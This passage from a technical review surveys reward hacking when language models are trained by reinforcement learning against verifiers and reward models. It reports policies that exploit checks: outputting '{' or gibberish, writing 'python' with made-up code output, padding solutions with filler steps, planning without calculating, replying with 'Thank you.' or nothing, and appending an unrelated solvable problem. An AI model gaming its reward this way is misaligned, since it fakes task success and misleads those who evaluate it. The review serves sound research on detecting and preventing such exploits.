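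A better verifier can't fix a bad rubric. After medical training with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8 percent of questions, but judges from the same panel who compared the responses without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, so adding material usually raised the score, even when some of it was wrong.

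### When a false positive grows

A rubric gives a graded score, so a response with several undeserved credits can outscore a better one. With a binary verdict, an error can at most tie with a correct solution. In theory, this difference determines whether false positives become more common relative to correct solutions. In the earlier three-class example, deceptive solutions overtook correct ones under exponential tilting because they scored 0.1 higher. If both had scored 1, their ratio would have stayed the same.

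*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training with binary rewards, at least in exact theory, as a filter that removes rejected solutions without changing the relative proportions of the accepted ones. Accuracy can't fall, because every accepted solution becomes more likely as the rejected ones disappear.

Huang and colleagues' run contradicts this prediction. Their verifier gave only binary verdicts, yet "{" and gibberish displaced correct solutions. These tricks worked only some of the time, so on average they scored lower than correct answers.

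Two groups have studied such failures by planting errors in the verifier. They used programs as controlled stand-ins for learned verifiers, so they know exactly which wrong answers the verifier accepts and can compute the gold reward of every solution.

### Planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four solutions per problem. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent with an error-free verifier.

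In one set of runs, the verifier accepted every correct answer and also any output that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6 percent when it was "python", compared with 85.6 percent with the error-free verifier.

The effect on the solutions depended on which word was rewarded. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote code in place of the arithmetic, made up its output and gave that as the answer, so the reward trained them to use a method that fails.

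The filter theory would not predict a collapse here. Suppose 5 percent of the initial outputs contain "python", all of them wrong, and 20 percent of the other outputs are correct. Correct solutions then make up 19 of every 24 accepted outputs, so accuracy should approach 79 percent.

The theory goes wrong by treating every finished solution as something that training can adjust separately. A correct solution and a "python" solution earn the same reward, but the policy can't produce a correct solution on demand. It can either attempt the arithmetic, which earns an average reward of 0.2 at first, or write "python", which always earns 1. In a group with one "python" output and three ordinary attempts, all three attempts are wrong 51 percent of the time, and "python" then has an advantage of 1.7. Training makes "python" outputs more common before the policy becomes good at arithmetic. The same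 reasoning applies to "{", which competes with attempts at hard problems rather than with finished correct solutions.

To predict which errors are harmful, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the pattern would have under the *error-free* verifier. It is positive if those outputs are correct more often than average and negative if they are correct less often. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases in place of single words:

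- Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse.
- Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage mostly led to a plateau.
- Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage often spread along with correct solutions, and accuracy leveled off.
- Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage became rarer still and did little harm.

A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the result of training. In another experiment, the verifier accepted answers within a certain relative distance of the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, so the rewards within a group hardly differed and learning stalled. Allowing errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, halved the accepted range and lowered the initial false positive rate, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided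 range probably pushes the policy toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

When Egashira and colleagues used an error-free verifier on every tenth step, the errors that had caused plateaus only slowed learning. The errors that had caused collapse still caused it unless they used the error-free verifier on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the pattern that triggered the error, but alongside correct arithmetic.

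### Errors shared across problems

A policy uses the same weights for every problem, so a reward on one problem also changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues isolated this effect in a setting small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems with two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the number of accepted errors per problem.

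Suppose the verifier accepts 13 as an answer to 7 × 8 but rejects it on the other 63 problems. Training on 7 × 8 makes 13 more likely. On the other problems, 13 earns no reward, so training makes it less likely there and, through the shared weights, also lowers its probability for 7 × 8. If the verifier accepts 13 everywhere, training on each of the 64 problems raises its probability.

Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8 percent of accepted answers, averaged over problems. When each accepted wrong answer belonged to only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent and accuracy reached 97 percent. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0 percent on average and accuracy at 84 percent. The share varied widely between these runs, and fell in five of the ten.

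The increase was much clearer with stronger updates. At three times the learning rate, the universal error's share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while single-problem errors still declined. With GRPO, the universal error's share rose by 66 points and that of single-problem errors fell by 10. At still higher learning rates, even single-problem errors grew and accuracy collapsed. Whether an error grew or declined therefore depended on the training settings, but at every learning rate at which training converged, having the same error occur in more problems made its share rise more or fall less.

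When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered. The share of errors fell by 9 points even for the universal error, whereas under the filter theory it would have stayed fixed. Training on a single problem favors whichever accepted answer is already more common, usually the correct one, as in Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO.

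This affects which errors a developer should fix first. Li and colleagues trained a model prone to both kinds of error, then compared two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the universal error led to 98.7 percent accuracy, while removing all the single-problem errors led to 90.9 percent. At the higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points.

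The researchers hypothesize that the same holds for large language models, but this is untested. The hypothesis is consistent with Huang and colleagues' run, in which the same few tricks could work on any problem.

### Random errors

If a verifier's errors are random, a policy has nothing to exploit. The verifier may reward a wrong solution by chance, but nothing in that solution's text makes the next wrong one more likely to be rewarded, so the mistaken rewards tend to cancel out over many samples. In Egashira and colleagues' runs and in Rad and colleagues' model, random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

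Policies can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems still rose from 5 to 72 percent, compared with 76 percent without noise.

In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for only 30 percent of the questions. The distribution of errors also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing all the rewards in up to 15 percent of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered it by 3 to 4.7. Errors that only slow learning still reduce final accuracy if training stops before the policy has caught up. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2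 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

Verifiers can also make consistent mistakes that a policy never learns to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by C. Zhang with incomplete tests for programs. The tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps.

Consistent false negatives are usually less dangerous than false positives, because a policy can learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a verifier that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though with a delay.

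Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. But the evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules

DeepSeek used no learned rewards in the reasoning training of R1, the model that popularized this kind of reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that it chose rule-based rewards because they are harder to hack. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rules at this stage checked only accuracy, format and consistent use of one language. DeepSeek added learned preference rewards in a later stage, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes as meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while further refining its reasoning.

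This choice produces more false negatives but fewer exploitable false positives. On Huang and colleagues' mathematics problems, the false negatives reduced performance only modestly, since adding the untuned language model to the program improved the benchmark average by 2.3 points. The addition also lengthened training by about a quarter. On their science questions, where correct answers take more varied forms, the program accepted only 47 percent of correct answers, and adding general-verifier raised the policy's score on GPQA-Diamond from 41.4 to 45.0 percent.

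## Reinforcement learning against process verifiers

Answer checks have two weaknesses as a reward. If every solution in a GRPO group is wrong, all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the problem. When a policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no correct solution. Answer checks also reward solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty steps. A process verifier could help with both problems because it scores each step. But reinforcement learning has to turn the step scores into a reward, and the rule for combining them largely determines which of the verifier's errors a policy learns to exploit.

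### Six rules applied to the same solutions

Suppose a process verifier gives the four steps of a correct solution 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. It gives the steps of a wrong solution, which has an error in its third step, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The policy could pad the wrong solution with six filler steps, such as restatements of the problem, that score 0.9 each. Or it could write only a harmless opening sentence, which scores 0.95.

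| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product | Last step | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, with six filler steps | 7.80 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

All six rules except the last rank the correct solution above the plain wrong one, but none ranks it first on its own. The sum ranks the padded solution highest, while the average, minimum, product and last step rank the opening sentence highest. The average and last step also rank the padded solution above the correct one.

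The last column uses the Delta rule from *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Each step earns its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step earns nothing. When the rewards are added up, every score except the first cancels out, so padding brings no gain. But the total also doesn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, so the rule needs an answer check as well. Delta can still guide training because many algorithms credit each step only with the rewards from that step onward. That credit equals the step's own score, so the faulty third step gets 0.2.

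The example assumes that the verifier scores filler without regard to earlier errors. A verifier that followed Uesato and colleagues' labeling rule, marking everything after an error as wrong, would give the filler low scores. Padding would then lower the average score but still raise the sum.

### Extra steps under a sum

Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MATH problems with PPO, adding the process verifier's step scores to a reward for the correct final answer. The policy became less accurate than one trained on the answer reward alone, and its solutions became longer, with more steps. When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the policy wrote a long series of very short steps, starting with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later including "Step nothing", which scored 0.13. The total reward was 146.42. The later steps scored badly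 but still raised the total, because the step scores were summed and any positive score increases a sum.

Their other remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the correct solution in the table would earn −0.1 and the wrong one −0.7, with or without filler. The opening sentence would earn 0, more than either solution, so Clip also depends on the answer check. Both remedies stabilized training.

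*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that negative scores for wrong steps don't solve the problem. In one example, a wrong solution has three planning steps followed by six calculating steps. The verifier gave the planning steps high scores and several of the calculating steps negative ones. If each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, the planning steps get 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the calculating steps get credits from −0.17 to −1.24. Training on this solution therefore encourages planning and discourages calculating. Policies trained this way did learn to plan without solving. One was given a trigonometric expression to compute and listed seven steps that named useful identities but never put in a number.

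Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. They approximate this by multiplying each score rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adding up the weighted scores as before. A small T puts almost all the weight on the lowest score. In the nine-step example, even with T = 1, all the credits become negative, and the first wrong step gets the largest penalty.

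They compared the two rules with the same verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on Lightman and colleagues' step labels. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was trained on about 8,000 MATH problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward also included some answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

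### Averages and the number of steps

Averaging step scores removes the direct reward for length. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for AI agents that operate computers, averages them for this reason. But a policy can still raise its average by adding steps that score higher than its existing ones.

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares the average with the minimum in a medical experiment with otherwise identical settings. The policies trained on multiple-choice questions without the answers, and an 8-billion-parameter medical process verifier supplied the reward. With the average, the reward approached 1.0 while accuracy ended 0.9 points below its starting value. With the minimum, Llama-3.1-8B's mean accuracy over four datasets rose from 63.5 to 74.0 percent. Training on the test questions may have enlarged this gain, but the policies did so under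 both rules.

In *ScalePRM* (2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues describe how a policy inflates an average. One of their rewards was

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y,

where n is the number of steps, k the number that the verifier marks correct, and y its verdict on the whole solution, either 1 or 0. A rejected solution with one wrong step out of four earns 0.30. If the policy splits the correct steps until there are 40 in total, it earns 0.39 for the same mathematics. During training, both the reward and the number of steps climbed steadily. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and took 39 steps for it by step 270, with simple additions spread over several steps. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four that they compared.

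Another of their rewards had the opposite effect, and the policy learned to put whole solutions into one step. This reward gave each correct step +1 and each incorrect step −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, and then compared every step with the average over all steps in the group. Before that comparison, each correct step in a ten-step solution earns 0.1, while a correct solution written as a single step earns 1.

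Cheng and colleagues observed the same behavior, but with a different cause. One version of their method subtracted a baseline, the average step reward of the other solutions in the group, once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. Their software treated a blank line as the end of a step, and the policy stopped writing blank lines. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps removed the incentive.

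In all these cases, the policy controlled where each step ended. If a rule depends on the number of steps, the policy can therefore manipulate that number without changing the mathematics.

### Empty replies under a minimum

Adding filler can't raise the minimum step score. The policy has to improve its worst step or leave it out, and leaving it out is often easier. Suppose each step of an honest attempt at a hard problem has a 10 percent chance of a low score. A ten-step attempt then avoids low scores only 35 percent of the time, while a response with only an opening sentence almost always avoids them. On an easy problem, the chance might be 1 percent per step. A ten-step attempt would then avoid low scores 90 percent of the time, so writing almost nothing would have much less of an advantage.

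Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Reward Under Attack*. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a process verifier's score as the only reward. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier and the minimum rule, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a verifier trained to find the first wrong step has no wrong step to penalize.

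This policy lost little reward by giving up, because AIME problems are far beyond most models of its size and its attempts to solve them seldom produced correct steps for the verifier to reward. The experiment shows that using the minimum step score can reward an empty reply, but it doesn't show how soon a more capable policy would learn to produce one.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments are more informative on that point, because their policies could solve many of the training problems. With the minimum rule and no answer checks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first improved from 39.5 to 49.3 percent. At about step 270, the verifier's reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers dropped. The policy had begun to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Every run that relied on the process verifier alone eventually failed this way. The 49.3 percent comes from the best saved checkpoint,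 so training to the end would have produced a much worse model.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this failure to the verifier scoring each step from only the problem and the text so far. A polite phrase is harmless at the start of a solution, but the verifier can't detect when the solution ends there.

Fan and colleagues set the reward to zero if their software could not extract an answer, because a policy could otherwise collect high step scores without choosing an option. A policy can still earn a high reward by writing one confident line and a guess, if the verifier scores that line highly.

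### Style and the last step

Tiwari and colleagues ran the same experiment with a second verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. This verifier estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step as the reward for the whole solution. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 percent. The policy wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning instead of collapsing to one sentence.

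To find out what the verifier was rewarding, the researchers took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43 percent) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to style. The general effect of rewording probably explains little of the drop, since rewording ordinary solutions in a separate test lowered their scores by only 0.02 on average, although that test used the larger Skywork verifier.

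The remaining 57 percent of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, because rewording leaves the number of steps and the general structure mostly intact, and the verifier may overrate those too. The near-zero accuracy in training also suggests that most of the gain did not come from better reasoning. But as with the other verifier, a small policy could earn little reward through correct reasoning on very hard problems, so 43 percent isn't an estimate for process verifiers in general.

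The researchers also used gradients to search for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. Gupta and Joshi point out that the Qwen verifier resisted this search but still failed under reinforcement learning.

### Using a process verifier only when every answer is wrong

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained policies with the product of the step scores as the only reward. Like the minimum, a product is low if any step scores low. After training, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 31.16 percent of GSM8K problems. A policy trained from the same model with answer checks as the reward solved 71.11 percent.

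At 7 billion parameters, the product did almost no harm, with a score of 92.00 percent compared with 92.33. This may be because a stronger policy can earn more of its reward without exploiting the verifier. But the researchers also trained the larger policy with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and so limits how much the policy can change. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size.

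Agrawal and colleagues then added a gate that uses the process verifier's reward only when all eight solutions in a group have wrong answers. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the reward comes only from the answer check. With the gate, the product reward gave 71.00 percent on GSM8K, about the same as answer checks alone. On a set of American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems, it gave 25.3 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for answer checks alone.

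The process verifier still had a substantial role with the gate in place, since the small policy failed on all eight attempts at 46 percent of the MATH problems before training. The gate probably worked partly because habits carry over between problems through the shared weights. A bad habit learned on problems the policy can't solve also lowers its accuracy on problems it can solve, where the answer check penalizes the habit.

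The full method also changes how the scores enter training. To compute each step's credit, it sums the scores from that step to the end, subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group, and divides by their standard deviation. Accuracy on GSM8K was 72.10 percent with the gate and 67.7 percent without it. Even the lower figure was much better than the accuracy with the product.

That seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that sums cause an early collapse. The length limit may explain part of the difference. Agrawal and colleagues limited their small policy to 512 tokens, which left little room for padding, while Cheng and colleagues allowed 8,192. The verifiers also differed. Even in the VeriGate experiments, the ungated sum lost accuracy on most benchmarks.

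Agrawal and colleagues prove that their credits don't change if a trick shifts or rescales all the step credits for a problem in the same way. This protects against a trick that every solution in the group uses equally. But while a trick is still spreading, only some solutions use it, and those can still gain an advantage.

Scoring with a second verifier gives more direct evidence of exploitation. The researchers scored the outputs of two policies with the Qwen verifier used in training and with Math-Shepherd, which neither policy had trained against. Both policies answered fewer than 2 percent of the problems correctly in this test.

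| Training reward | Qwen verifier | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The product-trained policy scored higher than VeriGate on the verifier it trained against, but lower on Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd is the weaker verifier, so its scores don't prove that VeriGate's solutions were sounder. They do suggest that much of the product-trained policy's reward depended on peculiarities of the verifier it trained against.

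### Do the benefits justify the risk?

A process verifier gives more scores per solution than an outcome verifier, and each score can be wrong. Whether the extra scores make it easier to exploit depends on how they are combined into a reward. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can exploit a single kind of overrated step by repeating it. If the reward is the minimum, a solution with wrong steps gets a high reward only if the verifier overrates all of them. For example, if the verifier overrated 10 percent of wrong steps independently, a solution with three wrong steps would get a high reward only once in 1,000 times. The actual rate may be higher because errors are seldom independent, and a policy can also write fewer steps so that fewer are checked.

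Process verifiers also have benefits. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, policies trained with process rewards reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30 percent of the training steps needed with answer checks. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small policy only on 2,969 MATH problems that the model had failed on every attempt after a first round of training. Answer checks provide almost no signal on such problems, and the policy trained with them solved 49.4 percent of GSM8K. Using the product of step scores as the reward raised this to 64.5 percent, even though the same reward had done badly on the full training set.

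These results suggest that the step scores measure more than style. They provide useful information, particularly where the answer check provides none, but longer or less restricted training can exhaust that information.

The strongest result in favor of a learned process verifier comes from Rahman and colleagues. Their 14-billion-parameter verifier generates a written explanation of its judgment of each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. Training with only this verdict as the reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six benchmarks from 34.5 to 47.4 percent, compared with 43.9 percent when the reward came from the answer key. The gap is still 3.7 points when results are averaged over 16 samples per problem, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it.

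However, this reward doesn't combine step scores, and the written explanations seem to matter more than the step judgments. On three of the benchmarks, a verifier that judged each step without explanation gave an accuracy of 34.0 percent, barely above the 33.5 percent from an outcome verifier. With explanations, accuracy was 41.1 percent. Crediting only steps whose judgments agreed with the advantage of the whole solution raised it to 44.0 percent. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, this method also led to step inflation.

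At first, policies could exploit even the verdict alone. They learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that they could solve. The verifier judged the appended problem and gave full marks. With the process verifiers, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by requiring exactly one answer and no text after it.

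Evidence for the other expected benefit, sounder reasoning, is weaker because these studies mostly measured final answers. Agrawal and colleagues' second verifier evaluates the reasoning, but it is itself a learned model.

Combining process scores with some answer checks has worked better than using process scores alone. When Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for only a tenth of their training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent when it trained on answer checks for all of them. Most of that five-point lead comes from one benchmark of 40 AMC problems, where the scores were 82.5 and 60.0 percent. Two other models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points.

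The mixture still needs careful weighting. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the policy had started producing long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers. The answer check accepted them, and the process verifier, whose training data contained no such repetition, did not score them lower. Within five updates, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply.

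## How verifier size and training data move the peak

A developer can try to make a verifier harder to exploit by training a larger model or giving it more labels. In experiments on preference reward models, both raise the highest gold reward the developer can reach. Several studies show that larger correctness verifiers are more accurate, but only one of the studies below followed the gold reward through its peak for two verifier sizes, with a single training run for each size.

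### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. They also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, the constant that governs the harm from further optimization, and each tenfold increase in size lowered β by about the same amount. The constant α, which governs the initial gain, also changed smoothly with size for best-of-n, but a single α fitted every size for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a larger proxy therefore mainly reduced later harm and did little to make early training more effective. Gao and colleagues interpreted the smaller β as greater robustness to responses unlike the training data.

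The invented constants below show how such a trend moves the peak. α is 1 throughout, and β falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size.

| Proxy size | Best-of-n: β | Peak at (nats) | Peak gold reward | Reinforcement learning: β | Peak at (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.250 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 30 million | 0.225 | 4.9 | 1.11 | 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 |
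| 300 million | 0.200 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| 3 billion | 0.175 | 8.2 | 1.43 | 0.35 | 41.0 | 2.24 |

Each equal decrease in β moves the peak further than the last. For best-of-n, the peak moves from about 150 samples to about 9,500. The shift is larger for reinforcement learning, where the peak depends exponentially on 1/β. The trend can't continue forever, because β would reach zero and the gold reward would then never fall.

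Because the trends are smooth, a developer can fit them to a few small reward models and predict the peak gold reward for a larger one, as Gao and colleagues did within the range they tested. But their largest proxy was half the size of the 6-billion-parameter gold model and had the same architecture. Larger proxies may have agreed with the gold model more partly because they were more similar to it, which wouldn't help them predict human judgments.

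### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons while keeping the proxy at 12 million parameters. For best-of-n, they tested every combination of proxy size and dataset size. More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed a less regular trend with dataset size than with proxy size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and using them to choose among 1,000 samples hardly raised the gold reward. Above that threshold, all sizes improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies didn't need much less data to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup.

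They also tested whether the small datasets had provided too few training steps, by comparing four epochs on 2,000 comparisons with one epoch on 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a validation loss of ln 2, or about 0.693.

| Training data | Epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
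| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The extra epochs did not change the gold reward, but the new comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues chose a range to straddle the threshold, so the contrast may be smaller for larger datasets.

### Equal validation loss

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. If so, an ordinary held-out test would be enough to predict robustness. They compared validation loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for the hypothesis.

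However, a gold reward at one value of n doesn't locate the peak. The earlier three-class example also gives reason to doubt that the hypothesis holds for verifiers in general. The verifier in that example gives deceptive solutions 0.99, correct ones 0.90 and ordinary wrong ones 0.20, and its average loss is 0.192. Deceptive solutions contribute only 0.005 of this, or about 2 percent, because they make up one solution in a thousand, yet they cause the entire decline in best-of-n accuracy. Another verifier without any blind spot could have the same loss if it were slightly less confident about ordinary solutions.

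Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models shared an architecture, a training method and a source of data, which may be why the models with lower loss were also more robust. This pattern did not hold when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier, which became more accurate on held-out answers but also easier to fool.

### A limit set by the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues propose a formula for the effect of data that Gao and colleagues could not find. The attainable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

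√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

They derive it from a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of responses to compare without knowing their rewards. A policy then receives the comparison results and a prompt, and picks a suitable response.

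1. A policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K), as explained earlier.
2. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average.
3. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could only pick the best of them. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average, and a slightly more careful version of this bound limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).
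4. Both limits apply, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).
5. A suitable procedure comes close to this limit. Choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes about M comparisons and ranks them all. For each prompt, draw about e^K of the suitable ones at random and return the highest-ranked. This costs at most K nats, and for large M and K it gains about σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}).

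The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large M the limit in step 4 and the gain in step 5 differ by at most a factor of about √2. If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), K is large, and M is 300,000, no policy can gain more than 5.2 standard deviations. The procedure ranks 774 responses and gains about 3.2 standard deviations.

The same growth rate holds when the comparisons contain random errors. In that case, the procedure ranks each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and the errors average out as the number of comparisons grows.

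### Testing the data law

The gold model in the experiment was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, and made 300 pairs of responses to each. They varied the dataset size from 600 comparisons (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts). They trained each proxy for one epoch and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with it, for n up to 8,192.

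They fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks of ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, trying four choices of f. R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that the fit explains.

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √ln M | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The logarithm is well supported, but the square root is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the first two fits were nearly equal. For the two larger proxies, trained on error-free comparisons, the square-root form predicted significantly better. In another test, the researchers drew each label at random, with probabilities based on the difference in gold reward, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels. The square-root form still explained about 95 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy, but ln M fitted very slightly better.

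The good fit from 600 comparisons upward makes a threshold near 2,000 unlikely in this experiment. Gao and colleagues found one there, but their experiment used very different models.

The larger datasets also contained more prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, although the law implies that the peak should come later with more data. If a well-trained proxy would have peaked beyond 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, the recorded maximum is too low.

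### What more data buys

In its simplest form, with K large enough not to matter and p left out, the law gives the relative gain from a larger dataset directly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the attainable gain by

√(ln 300,000 / ln 600) = √(12.6 / 6.4) = 1.40.

The formula implies that 500 times as much data raises the gain by about 40 percent, and that doubling the gain would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons. These figures are not measurements, and the fitted curves include a free constant a that changes the ratio. The ratio also depends on p. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, the upper limit from step 4 grows by 84 percent over the same range.

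The law also suggests how much optimization a dataset can support. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about ln(pM), because a smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain and a larger one risks overoptimization. Doubling the data adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to this budget. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to ln n − 1, twice as many comparisons therefore support about twice as many samples. The estimate is less optimistic for the procedure in step 5, where the gain stops growing at K = ln(p√(2M)). Doubling the data then adds only 0.35 nats, and doubling the usable number of samples takes four times the data.

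The theory explains why gains run out but not why the gold reward falls. The proof uses a proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With that proxy, the average gold reward equals the average proxy reward, so further optimization leads at worst to a plateau. A real reward model can also give high scores to responses about which its training data contains no useful information. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that such errors cause the decline. The law therefore sets an upper limit on the peak, and an imperfectly trained proxy may peak earlier and lower.

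### Does the law hold for correctness verifiers?

The experiment used preference scores as its gold reward, so it leaves this question open. At least two of the model's assumptions don't hold when the gold reward is correctness.

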